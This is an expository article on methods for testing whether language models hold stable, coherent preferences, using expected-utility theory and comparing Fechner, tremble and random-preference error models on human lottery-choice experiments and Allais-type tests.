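# Testing whether AI systems have stable, coherent preferences: expected-utility models and theories of error

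## Preferences, utility and noisy choice

A preference ranks one option above another, such as tea above coffee. A utility function represents these rankings by giving higher numbers to preferred options. Economists have long fitted utility functions to human choices, and researchers now fit them to the choices of AI systems too. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained to continue a text one piece at a time.

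In a typical experiment, researchers give a model two options and ask it to reply with a single letter or digit. They repeat this over many pairs, then search for numbers that reproduce the replies. The options vary widely. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible events, like "You receive a pet parrot". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used investment portfolios, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of moral wrongs.

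Models' preferences matter partly because people delegate decisions to them. As Buchanan and Foster point out, nobody who does this can specify their wishes for every case in advance, so the model's own tendencies settle the cases left open. Mazeika and colleagues are more concerned with danger, which depends on a capable system's inclinations as well as its abilities. Both concerns assume that the model has preferences. Its answers rarely fit a set of utilities perfectly, which could mean that the preference is fixed but the answers are noisy, that the preference shifts, or that there was never a single preference.

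### From a ranking to expected utility

A ≽ B means that the chooser considers A at least as good as B. The chooser strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold. These comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces the ranking exists exactly when both conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out this result.

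The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. A dealer trades her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. She now holds the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer. (The argument needs her to keep paying however much she has already lost, which a critic can deny.)

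A utility function of this kind is only ordinal, meaning that its numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so average utilities can't be used to rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the top outcome's utility from 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

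To get numbers that can bear averaging, decision theorists bring in lotteries, options that give stated outcomes with stated probabilities, and add two conditions:

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p the chooser is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then mixing both with the same third option C, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

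John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem in 1944. It states that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: EU(L) = Σ pₖ u(Oₖ). The chooser doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as some such function fits its preferences.

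The proof also provides a way to measure utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales represent the same preferences because expected utility is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every number by a positive constant and adds another constant. Such a transformation preserves ratios of differences but can change the zero point and the unit, so it is meaningless to say that one option has twice the utility of another, or to compare one chooser's numbers directly with another's.

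People do not reliably meet the four conditions. Maurice Allais constructed the best-known counterexample in 1953. Many people choose 2,400 dollars for certain over a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. But when the choice is between a draw in which 34 of the 100 tickets pay 2,400 dollars and one in which 33 pay 2,500, with the rest paying nothing, many choose the second draw. If zero dollars has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function is consistent with both.

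### Stated and revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On this approach, called revealed preference, a person who picks X when Y was available shows that X is at least as good for her as Y. A stated preference is what she reports when asked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, such a report can be read as one more piece of behaviour or as testimony from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Those who hold that preferences are states of mind would not accept a machine's report as such testimony, although they grant that a machine's behaviour can have the form of choice.

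A forced choice between described outcomes falls somewhere between a stated and a revealed preference. The model has to pick one and cannot reply that it depends, but its choice has no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues ask which of two states of the world the model would prefer, require it to answer "A" or "B", and class the answers as stated preferences. Buchanan and Foster collect portfolio choices in nearly the same format and treat them as revealed preferences. Despite the different labels, both studies collect much the same kind of evidence, and neither shows what a model would do if its answer moved real money.

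If preference means nothing more than choice, a format that forces a choice on every question also guarantees completeness. Studies that report on completeness are therefore measuring something else under that name. Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisive the answers are and how steady they are across framings, while Buchanan and Foster measure the probability that the reply is one of the permitted labels.

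Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, claim only that a model behaves as if preference orderings had generated its choices, and do not specify the mechanism. Fitting a utility function requires only this as-if claim.

### Three questions about coherence

"Coherent preferences" can mean three things. The first is that a single ranking of the options fits the choices. Mazeika and colleagues use "coherent" in this sense, for preferences that are complete and transitive, and treat expected utility as a separate property. The second is that choices between lotteries follow expected utility, which an experiment without lotteries cannot show. The third is stability, which means that the same utility function still fits a month later, when the questions are reworded, or in the middle of another task.

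A good result on a test of stability, transitivity or expected-utility maximisation is little evidence about the other two. Someone with the preferences in Allais's paradox can rank all lotteries without a cycle and still violate expected-utility theory. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, every time and in every wording, has stable preferences but no consistent ranking. A chooser could also maximise expected utility at every moment and still be unstable because its utility function keeps changing.

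Unstable preferences can look like a failure to rank the options. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C when answering a third of all questions, B, C, A for another third, and C, A, B for the rest. In the pooled answers, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. These results form a cycle, even though each answer followed a proper ranking. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, from the eighteenth century, which Chawla and colleagues apply to rankings within a single model. Pooling can also produce a misleading ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged a model's choices over several sets of questions, they often got a tidy ranking that matched none of the sets.

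### Asking a language model the same question again

A language model handles text in tokens, units of roughly a word or part of a word. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token. If token i has logit uᵢ, its probability is exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the draw more random.

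If a model's logit for "A" exceeds its logit for "B" by 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model replies "A" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. The logits are identical in all three cases, so how often a model contradicts itself on an identical prompt depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses. Near a temperature of zero, the model would reply "A" every time, but it would do the same if the gap were only 0.01, so perfect consistency at that temperature isn't evidence of a strong preference.

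When a developer exposes a model's answer probabilities, an experimenter can read them without repeating the question. Wasson and colleagues did this with five models, and note that research on people can only approximate these probabilities from repeated trials. Because the method captures the answer before any reasoning, they ran every model with reasoning off. They also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide the probabilities. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster used repeated sampling, as one would with human subjects.

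Sampling the same prompt again is the form of repetition that changes the least. In a fresh session nothing carries over from the previous reply, so the replies are independent draws from one distribution. A person who meets a question twice may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, or change it out of boredom, so treating her two answers as statistically independent is an assumption that may not hold. Resampling thus gives a cleaner estimate for a language model than for a person, but only of one probability for one exact string of text. Even a thousand draws cannot show whether that probability would change if the question were presented slightly differently.

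Many models have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the list. Averaging over both orders of the options can make this bias look like indifference. In an extreme case, a model picks whichever option comes first 90% of the time. Option A then gets 90% in one order and 10% in the other, which averages to 50%, the same figure that true indifference would give. Mazeika and colleagues swap the order and pool the counts. Wasson and colleagues also analyse the two orders separately, which lets them distinguish bias from indifference.

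Rewording a question tests whether a preference depends on the options or on the phrasing. Chawla and colleagues asked each question in four wordings and with the options in both orders, labelled the options at random, and sampled each of the eight combinations of wording and order repeatedly. This let them check whether contradictions remained when the wording and order were fixed.

Inconsistent choices are harder to interpret when the surrounding task changes. A model might weigh cost against safety one way in a questionnaire and another way halfway through a purchasing job, and the difference could be sensible. The philosopher John Broome holds that if context changes how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include the context. But if every difference in context is allowed to count, any pattern of choices can be described as consistent, so an experimenter has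 to decide beforehand which differences count.

Asking a later version of a model the same question compares two systems, which usually differ in more than age. Chawla and colleagues compare Google's Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, but the newer model has 31 billion parameters (numbers set during training) and the older has 12 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new generation from the effect of size.

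### Why a test needs a theory of error

A single choice of B refutes a theory on which a chooser strictly prefers A to B and always picks what she prefers. A theory on which she picks A nine times in ten predicts an occasional B, so only the frequency of Bs can count against it. Twelve Bs in twenty independent trials would count heavily against it, because the chance of getting at least that many under the theory is below one in ten million.

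Random error can also produce contradictions between answers to different questions. Suppose a chooser ranks A above B and B above C, but has a 10% chance of slipping on each comparison. If asked about each of the three pairs once, the chooser will give answers that form a cycle 9% of the time, even though the underlying preference is transitive. Flipping a coin for each answer would produce a cycle only 25% of the time, because only two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. A cycle rate of 5%, for example, is therefore hard to interpret without working out what rate the theory predicts and what rate chance alone would give.

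An error theory predicts choices by converting preferences into choice probabilities. For instance, it may add noise that matters most in close calls, allow an occasional random pick, or have the chooser draw a new ranking each time. Another approach is to measure how far the choices depart from the preference theory being tested, such as by counting the fewest answers that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking, and compare the result with that of a random chooser. Economists' tests on budget choices mostly use this second approach. It requires fewer assumptions, but the measure alone cannot show whether an inconsistency is a mistake or a change of preference.

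The result of a coherence test can depend on which error theory the analyst picks. For Wasson and colleagues, variable choices do not by themselves show irrationality. One standard they apply requires a single ranking that the chooser follows at least half the time on every pair. The model that rotates through three orders fails this standard because its majority choices form a cycle, but it passes a second standard that allows a new ranking at each choice. They also describe a chooser with the opposite result, who always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time. These choices meet the first standard with the ranking x, y, z. They fail the second because any ranking with x above y and y above z must also put x above z, so no mixture of rankings can produce them.

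## Three theories of error, compared on human lottery choices

People who face the same pair of lotteries twice often change their answer. In a 1994 study whose data became a standard set for research on this, the economists John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people 100 questions about pairs of lotteries. They repeated all the questions several days later, in a new order and with left and right swapped. About a quarter of the answers changed, even though each session ended with a real payout on one randomly drawn question. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) reports switching rates of 15% to 30% from experiments going back to 1951. People also switch when the two questions are only a few minutes apart, according to Wilcox in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*.

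Converting the switching rate into a rate of mistakes assumes that each question has a right answer and that it is the same on both days. Under that assumption, if each answer has the same probability ε of being wrong, two answers to one question differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so a switching rate of 25% implies that about 15% of answers are wrong. But someone who switched because they felt a little bolder on the second day may have answered correctly both times.

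### From utilities to choice probabilities

To fit an error theory, an analyst works out the probability it gives to each observed answer and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood, and the analyst looks for the parameter values that make it as large as possible. Suppose a person makes N choices, each between an option Aᵢ and an option Bᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 if she takes Aᵢ and 0 if she takes Bᵢ. If Pᵢ is the predicted probability of Aᵢ, and the answers are independent of each other, the likelihood is

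L = Πᵢ Pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ).

The error theories differ only in the formula for Pᵢ. For example, suppose someone chooses between 40 for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, and her utility for an amount x is x^r. She is risk-averse if r is below 1, and more so the lower r is. At r = 0.5, the sure 40 has a utility of 6.325 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so she prefers the sure amount by 1.325.

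The Fechner model takes its name from Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century psychologist who studied how people perceive physical differences. It adds random noise to the difference in utility:

P(A) = F(λ[EU(A) − EU(B)]).

Here λ is the scale parameter, and F is an S-shaped function, usually the normal or logistic distribution function, that turns any number into a probability. With the logistic function and λ = 1, the chooser takes the sure 40 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.325)), or 79%.

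In the tremble model the chooser follows her preference except that, with a fixed probability ω, she picks at random. She therefore takes the better option with probability 1 − ω/2. A 10% tremble gives 95% safe choices in the example, because half of the random picks land on the sure amount anyway. An equivalent version says that she picks the wrong option with probability ε = ω/2. If a utility function mispredicts m of the N answers, the logarithm of the likelihood is then

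ln L = m ln ε + (N − m) ln(1 − ε),

which is highest when ε = m/N. As long as fewer than half the answers are wrong, the best-fitting utility function is simply the one with the fewest wrong predictions. Under the Fechner model a wrong prediction costs little if the two utilities are close and a great deal if they are far apart. Under the tremble model every wrong prediction costs the same.

The random preference model, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1963, has no error term at all. The chooser draws a value of r each time and follows it exactly, so P(A) is the probability of drawing a value at which A has the higher expected utility. In the example, 40^r exceeds 0.5 × 100^r whenever r is below 0.756. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a safe choice is Φ((0.756 − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution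 function. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 this comes to about 80%. (About 5% of the draws are negative, and x^r then no longer describes someone who likes money. The calculation treats these draws as extreme risk aversion.)

The Fechner and random preference models thus give nearly the same answer here, and a tremble of 40% would also give 80%. Each theory has a parameter that can be tuned to match the observed frequency, so no number of repetitions of this one choice can distinguish them, and an experiment has to vary the choice.

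### Close calls, higher stakes and dominated options

The table uses the same parameter values as the example but different options. Each figure is the predicted share of choices that go to the first option.

| First option | Second option | Fechner | Tremble | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for sure | 50% chance of 100 | 79% | 95% | 80% |
| 26 for sure | 50% chance of 100 | 52% | 95% | 52% |
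| 24 for sure | 50% chance of 100 | 47% | 5% | 48% |
| 4,000 for sure | 50% chance of 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 80% |
| Even chance of 20 or 0.05 | Even chance of 20 or 0 | 53% | 95% | 100% |

At r = 0.5 the gamble is worth exactly as much as a sure 25. The tremble model therefore predicts that the chance of choosing the sure amount jumps from 5% to 95% as that amount passes 25, while the other two models predict a gradual rise. People's consistency varies with the pair of options. Loomes and colleagues had 274 people make nine choices six times each. Only 130 people gave the same answer all six times when choosing between a 25% chance of 84 euros and a 55% chance of 36 euros. 245 people did when choosing between an 80% chance of 22 euros, with nothing otherwise, and an 80% chance of 20 euros, with 8 euros otherwise. If everyone had the same chance of a wrong answer, it would have to be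 about 12% for the first pair and 2% for the second, so a single tremble rate cannot fit both.

Raising the stakes a hundredfold multiplies the utility difference in the example by ten, so the Fechner model predicts almost perfect consistency. The random preference model still predicts 80%, because with power utility only the ratio of the prizes matters. The Fechner prediction holds only if λ is the same at both stakes. If the noise grows with the prizes, it can cancel the effect of the larger utility difference.

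In the last row the first option dominates the second, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. Every utility function that increases with money favours it, so the random preference model predicts that people will always choose it. But the advantage is tiny compared with the noise in the Fechner model, which therefore predicts that people will often choose the dominated option. Loomes and colleagues compare this prediction with a 1998 experiment by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in which 92 people answered 45 questions twice. On the 40 questions without a dominated option, 18.4% of answers changed between the first and second time. On the other five, people chose the dominated option in 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4%, even though these pairs mostly had smaller differences in expected value. The Fechner model can fit this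 result if we assume that people spot and discard dominated options before weighing the rest, but this adds a rule for one kind of question and leaves the noise in all other questions unchanged.

### Fitting the theories to the same people

In the same year as Hey and Orme, David Harless and Colin Camerer used a constant error rate, ε, to compare theories of risky choice across 23 existing data sets. Three questions with two options each have eight possible patterns of answers, and a theory of preference permits only some of them. The method attributes any other pattern to errors in answering. A given pattern that differs from a person's true one in one answer has probability ε(1 − ε)², and one that differs in two answers has probability ε²(1 − ε). Harless and Camerer pooled everyone in a data set and assumed the same ε for all of them. Expected utility did well when both lotteries in a pair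 had the same possible prizes, and poorly otherwise.

Hey and Orme fitted a Fechner model with normal noise to each person separately. They concluded that expected utility plus noise described many people reasonably well and that economists should think more about the noise. The two papers differed in both their error theory and whether they pooled people, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

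Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, therefore fitted both error theories to Hey and Orme's data, separately for each person. They combined each one with nine theories of preference, including expected utility and several generalisations of it, and fitted every combination to the first session, the second session and both together. They ranked the resulting 4,320 fitted models by likelihood, with a penalty for extra parameters. The constant error rate ranked higher on average. The fitting method probably did not create this advantage, because the search routine for that model could miss the best parameter values, which would only have made it look worse.

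People differed sharply in which theory of error fitted them better, which the average doesn't show. For two of the four people whose rankings Carbone and Hey print in full, all nine models with a constant error rate fitted better than all nine with Fechner noise. For another person, eight of the nine best-fitting models used Fechner noise. Many more people leaned clearly towards one theory or the other than would by chance. Which theory fitted better also depended on the theory of preference and on the session. When Carbone and Hey assumed that people maximise expected value, Fechner noise fitted 28 of the 80 people better in the first session and 40 in the second. They concluded that it would be seriously misleading to look for one error theory for everyone, and suggested that how people err depends on how they work out their choice.

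Random preference was missing from that contest. In 2002 Loomes and Sugden, with Peter Moffatt, compared all three theories on the data from the 1998 experiment, which consisted of two samples of 46 people with 90 choices each. The best fit combined random preference with a small tremble. The tremble is there partly for a technical reason: random preference gives a dominated choice a probability of zero, and one zero makes the whole likelihood zero. With the tremble added, the probability of a safe choice in the running example becomes

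(1 − ω)Φ((0.756 − μ)/σ) + ω/2,

and an occasional lapse no longer sinks the model. The best-fitting version also let people weight probabilities unevenly, which expected utility does not allow.

Trembles became rarer as people gained experience. Wilcox notes a related trend in several experiments, including Hey and Orme's, where people made safer choices more often as they repeated the questions. He thinks a small fall in noise probably explains it. Whatever the cause, the first and second answers to a question come from slightly different distributions, so an analyst who pools them assumes more stability than the data fully support.

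Even a correct model can predict badly when it is estimated from only 100 choices per person. Wilcox simulated people with fixed preferences and fixed noise, gave them 100 of Hey and Orme's questions, estimated each person's parameters, and used the estimates to predict 50 choices that involved a different set of prizes. The true choice probabilities would have explained 60% to 70% of the differences between people in how often they chose safely. The estimated probabilities typically explained barely 10%, and counting each person's safe choices in the first 100 questions worked much better. Predictions got worse with a more flexible theory of preference, and also with the tractable versions of random preference. So when a risk attitude estimated on one set of questions fails to predict a person's answers to another set, that alone is not evidence that the person's preferences changed.

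### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Suppose the chooser in the example becomes more cautious and her r falls from 0.5 to 0.1. She should now take the sure 40 more often, but with the noise unchanged, the Fechner model predicts that her share of safe choices falls from 79% to 66%. As r approaches zero, x^r approaches 1 for every positive amount, so the utility difference shrinks relative to the noise and the prediction moves towards 50%.

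Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that this is a general problem for standard random utility models, which add independent noise to each option's utility. With two options, these models amount to a Fechner model. They call a model monotone if shifting the preference parameter towards an option always makes that option more likely to be chosen. The standard models can violate this sharply for both risk and time preferences.

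Rescaling the utility function fixes the example above, but not the general problem. Economists often divide x^r by r, which also allows r to be negative or zero (where the formula becomes the logarithm of x). The problem still occurs if the losing ticket pays 10 instead of nothing. Someone with r = 0 then takes the sure 40 about 56% of the time, while someone with r = −1, who is far more risk-averse, takes it only about 51% of the time.

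If two values of r predict the same share of safe choices, the analyst cannot tell from that share which one is right. The estimate for someone who nearly always plays safe may be too low or too high, depending on the other questions in the experiment. The random preference model avoids this problem because lowering the mean of r while keeping its spread the same always puts more draws below 0.756, which makes safe choices more frequent.

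Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, had already identified this fault in the standard models and proposed a remedy called contextual utility. It keeps the Fechner form but divides the utility difference by the range of utilities in the choice at hand:

P(A) = F(λ[EU(A) − EU(B)] / [u(best prize) − u(worst prize)]).

In the original example the best prize is 100 and the worst is zero, so the fraction equals 0.4^r − 0.5, which rises steadily as r falls. With λ = 10, chosen to give the same 79% at r = 0.5, the model predicts 93% safe choices at r = 0.3 and 98% at r = 0.1. Multiplying all the prizes by 100 does not change these figures. Wilcox tested contextual utility on a single data set, where it explained choices at least as well as its rivals and predicted them particularly well.

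### Testing the noise directly

The model that fits best in a comparison may still be wrong. Instead of comparing fitted models, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, tested an assumption behind the Fechner model. The strictest form of the model gives every lottery the same amount of noise. They tested a looser version, in which one lottery may be noisier than another, but a lottery's noise doesn't depend on the alternative. If the looser version fails, so does the strict one.

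The experiment compared a long shot, a 25% chance of £40, with a safer bet on £10. The safer bet's chance of winning was 90% for half of the 138 participants and 65% for the other half. Each participant chose between each bet and each of four sure amounts, from £4 to £10, and then between each bet and each of four lotteries with a 10% to 25% chance of £60. Every choice came up at least three times. People take a bet less often as the alternative improves, and the decline is more gradual for a noisier bet. If the long shot is the noisier bet, its decline should be more gradual against both the sure amounts and the £60 lotteries.

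Choices of the long shot declined more gradually than choices of the safer bet when the alternatives were sure amounts, as if the long shot were noisier, but this order reversed when the alternatives were the £60 lotteries. Three repetitions are too few to trace a curve for each person, so Butler and colleagues computed a cruder index of how each person's slope changed. The index changed in the direction of the reversal for 72% of the people who saw one version of the safer bet and 74% of those who saw the other, and in the opposite direction for 13% and 15%. The pattern in the averages therefore does not come from mixing different kinds of people.

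Contextual utility can explain only half of this. In comparisons with a sure amount, the prizes range up to £40 for the long shot and up to £10 for the safer bet, so the model divides the utility differences by different numbers and the slopes differ as observed. With the £60 lotteries, the range is always £0 to £60, so the model uses the same divisor for both bets and cannot reverse the slopes.

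Random preference can explain both halves. Someone whose r varies between 0.5 and 1.5 would value the long shot at between £2.50 and almost £16, but a 90% chance of £10 at between £8.10 and £9.30, so a £2 change in the sure amount changes many more of her choices about the safer bet than about the long shot. If she instead values each bet by the chance of winning £60 that she thinks is equally good, the long shot is worth between a 14% and a 20% chance, and the safer bet between 6% and 37%. Butler and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a set of twenty such utility functions. A model by Pavlo Blavatskyy, which compares each option with the best lottery that both of them dominate, reproduced it too. These results show what each model can produce, but they are not fits to the data, and Butler and colleagues do not claim to know which model is right.

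Loomes and colleagues found a similar reversal when people valued lotteries. Their 274 participants stated, six times for each lottery, the sure sum they considered as good as the lottery, and also the chance of winning 120 euros they considered as good. The sure sums varied most for the riskiest lotteries and the chances varied most for the safest ones, which again contradicts the idea that noise belongs to the lottery. The two lotteries that 245 people judged so consistently are also evidence against the Fechner model. Both have an expected value of 17.60 euros. When Loomes and colleagues compared each person's sure sums for the two lotteries, the riskier one had the higher value in 41% of comparisons, yet people chose it only 55 times out of 1,644. If people relied on noisy impressions of value in both tasks, their choices should have been nearly as mixed as their valuations. On the random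 preference account they need not be, because any risk-averse utility function favours the safer lottery, however much the function itself varies.

The same experiment also provides evidence against random preference. In it, 148 people gave the 25% chance of 84 euros a higher typical value in money than the 55% chance of 36 euros, but a lower typical value in chances of 120 euros, and nobody did the opposite. Random slips around one ranking would produce both patterns, and so would random draws from a set of utility functions ranging from cautious to bold. Loomes and colleagues concluded that people's underlying preferences are systematically intransitive. Their argument assumes that people draw on the same mix of preferences when they choose between lotteries, value them in money and value them in chances of 120 euros. Without this assumption, preferences could still be transitive, but they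 would not be stable across the tasks.

### Mistake or preference

The chooser in the example takes the gamble about 20% of the time under both the Fechner and the random preference models. If the Fechner model is right and r = 0.5 is her true preference, each of those choices is a mistake that loses her 15, since she gives up 40 for something she values at 25. A tremble is also a mistake, and it is equally likely whether the loss is large or small. Under the random preference model she loses nothing, because she takes the gamble only when she has drawn an r above 0.756 and therefore prefers it.

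Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, argues that random preference cannot support coherent claims about what is good for a chooser, whereas the other two models can. To say that a bad insurance choice harmed someone, an economist needs a fixed preference to measure the harm against. This argument concerns what the models are useful for, and it does not show that people's preferences are fixed. The Fechner formula also does not require treating the noise as a mistake. Butler and colleagues use "error" as statisticians do, to mean an unexplained disturbance, and say explicitly that they do not mean miscalculations or lapses of attention.

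The choice between these readings affects conclusions about welfare as well as the fit to the data. When Monroe calculated how much simulated populations lose through inconsistent choices, the parts of the model that describe noise tended to affect the answer more than the preferences did.

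## Testing expected utility when choices are noisy

The common ratio test uses two choices to check the independence condition. In the classic version, from a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. They also choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which are the same options with every winning probability divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, an expected-utility maximiser prefers the sure 3,000 when u(3,000) exceeds 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives the condition for preferring the 25% chance of 3,000, so she must favour the safer option in both pairs or in neither. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80% of people took the sure amount but only 35% took the 25% chance. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect, and it is one form of the Allais paradox.

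Suppose someone maximises expected utility, but with Fechner noise, and takes the sure 3,000 with probability 0.8. With the logistic function, her log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities) are proportional to the difference in expected utility. Here they are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Dividing the winning probabilities by four also divides the difference in utility by four, while the noise stays the same. Her log odds in the second pair are therefore 0.347, and she takes the safer option only 58.6% of the time.

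If her two answers are statistically independent, she takes the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance, as in the Allais paradox, in 0.8 × 0.414 = 33% of cases. She makes the opposite switch in 0.2 × 0.586 = 12%. An experimenter who counted reversals would find nearly three times as many in the direction of the paradox as in the opposite direction, although her preferences satisfy the independence axiom exactly.

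Under the tremble model, she would take the safer option 80% of the time in both pairs, and the two kinds of reversal would each occur in 16% of cases. A random preference model gives the same result if every utility function she draws obeys expected utility. An excess of Allais reversals is therefore evidence against expected utility if either of these theories of error is right, but expected utility with Fechner noise predicts the excess. Contextual utility doesn't remove the problem, because the prizes range from 0 to 4,000 in both pairs, so the model divides both utility differences by the same number.

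The 100-ticket version of the Allais paradox, which Kahneman and Tversky adapted from Allais's example, avoids this problem. Its two pairs differ only in a consequence that both options share, a 66% chance of 2,400 in one pair and of nothing in the other. The shared consequence cancels out of the difference in expected utility between the options, so that difference is the same in both pairs, and under Fechner noise the choice probabilities are the same too. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of aligning AI with human preferences, distinguishes this common consequence effect from the common ratio effect and gave people both kinds of question.

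The Fechner case can arise in language models. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token from a model's probabilities is mathematically the same as adding independent noise to each logit and picking the highest. If a model's logits are proportional to expected utility, sampling its answers will therefore produce a spurious common ratio effect, whose size depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example makes the Allais reversal 33% of the time. At 0.1, its log odds in the two choices are 13.86 and 3.47, and the reversal rate falls to 3%.

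### Valuations instead of choices

In 2024 the economists Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and three colleagues proposed asking people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them. In one question, people state the sure amount they consider as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. In the other, they state the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same amount, m, in both cases, because u(m) = 0.8 × u(4,000) and 0.25 × u(m) = 0.2 × u(4,000) have the same solution. If her utility is the square root of the money, m is 2,560. Someone with Kahneman and Tversky's pattern would answer less than 3,000 to the first question and more than 3,000 to the second.

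Noise makes the two answers differ on any one occasion, but analysts hope it doesn't make either one systematically higher. If so, they can check whether the two averages are equal (the mean test) or whether each answer is higher half the time (the sign test). Using these tests, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio effect in their new experiments, though individuals varied considerably.

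Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can bias valuations too. Suppose noise raises or lowers the square-root chooser's utility by 3, with equal probability. Her answer to the question about the sure amount is then either 2,265 or 2,873, for an average of 2,569. In the scaled-down question, the same noise has four times the effect because only a quarter of the prize's utility counts. Her answer is then either 1,490 or 3,918, for an average of 2,704. The gap between the averages is in the direction of the common ratio effect, but it arises only because squaring a noisy number raises its average, more so when the noise is larger.

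They also prove a much more general result for gambles that pay off more than half the time. For any two positive average valuations, there is an expected-utility maximiser, with power utility and noise symmetric around zero, whose answers have those averages. A test of means therefore cannot reject expected utility unless the analyst restricts the chooser's risk aversion or the noise.

The sign test does better in the example because each answer is higher half the time if the errors are independent. But if the errors in a person's two answers are correlated, the share of times one answer is higher can be anything between 0 and 1, even if each error on its own is symmetric around zero. For example, one answer might be slightly higher almost every time and far lower the rest of the time. McGranaghan and colleagues had proved the sign test unbiased under an assumption that restricts such correlations.

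Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend going back to choices and comparing majorities. Their weak test requires that the safer option be chosen equally often in both pairs. Their strong test requires only that it be chosen at least half the time in both pairs or in neither. Fechner noise cannot make an expected-utility maximiser fail the strong test, because dividing a utility difference by four does not change its sign. The chooser who picks the safer option 80% of the time in one pair and 58.6% in the other passes the strong test, while Kahneman and Tversky's results of 80% and 35% fail it.

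The table gives their results on when each test is unbiased, meaning that noise alone does not produce systematic violations. Random expected utility is the random preference model restricted to expected-utility rankings.

| Source of noise | Weak choice test | Strong choice test | Mean valuation test | Sign valuation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expected utility | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
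| Fechner noise | Biased | Unbiased | Biased | Unbiased under further conditions |
| Random errors in perceived probabilities and in utilities | No result given | Unbiased under further conditions | Biased | Biased under further conditions |

They also question whether a test of expected utility should allow for Fechner noise. Adding independent noise to the value of every lottery produces rankings that almost never satisfy the independence axiom, so a theorist can argue that a chooser with this noise violates expected utility at each choice. On this view, random expected utility is the proper noisy version of the theory, and the weak test is valid after all. The argument is less persuasive for a language model whose sampling noise is known to have the Fechner form.

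The evidence on people depends heavily on which test is used. A 2023 survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues covers 143 experiments. About 79% of them show a common ratio effect on the weak test, compared with 41% on the strong test, where 7% show the reverse effect. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, the common ratio effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases on the strong test.

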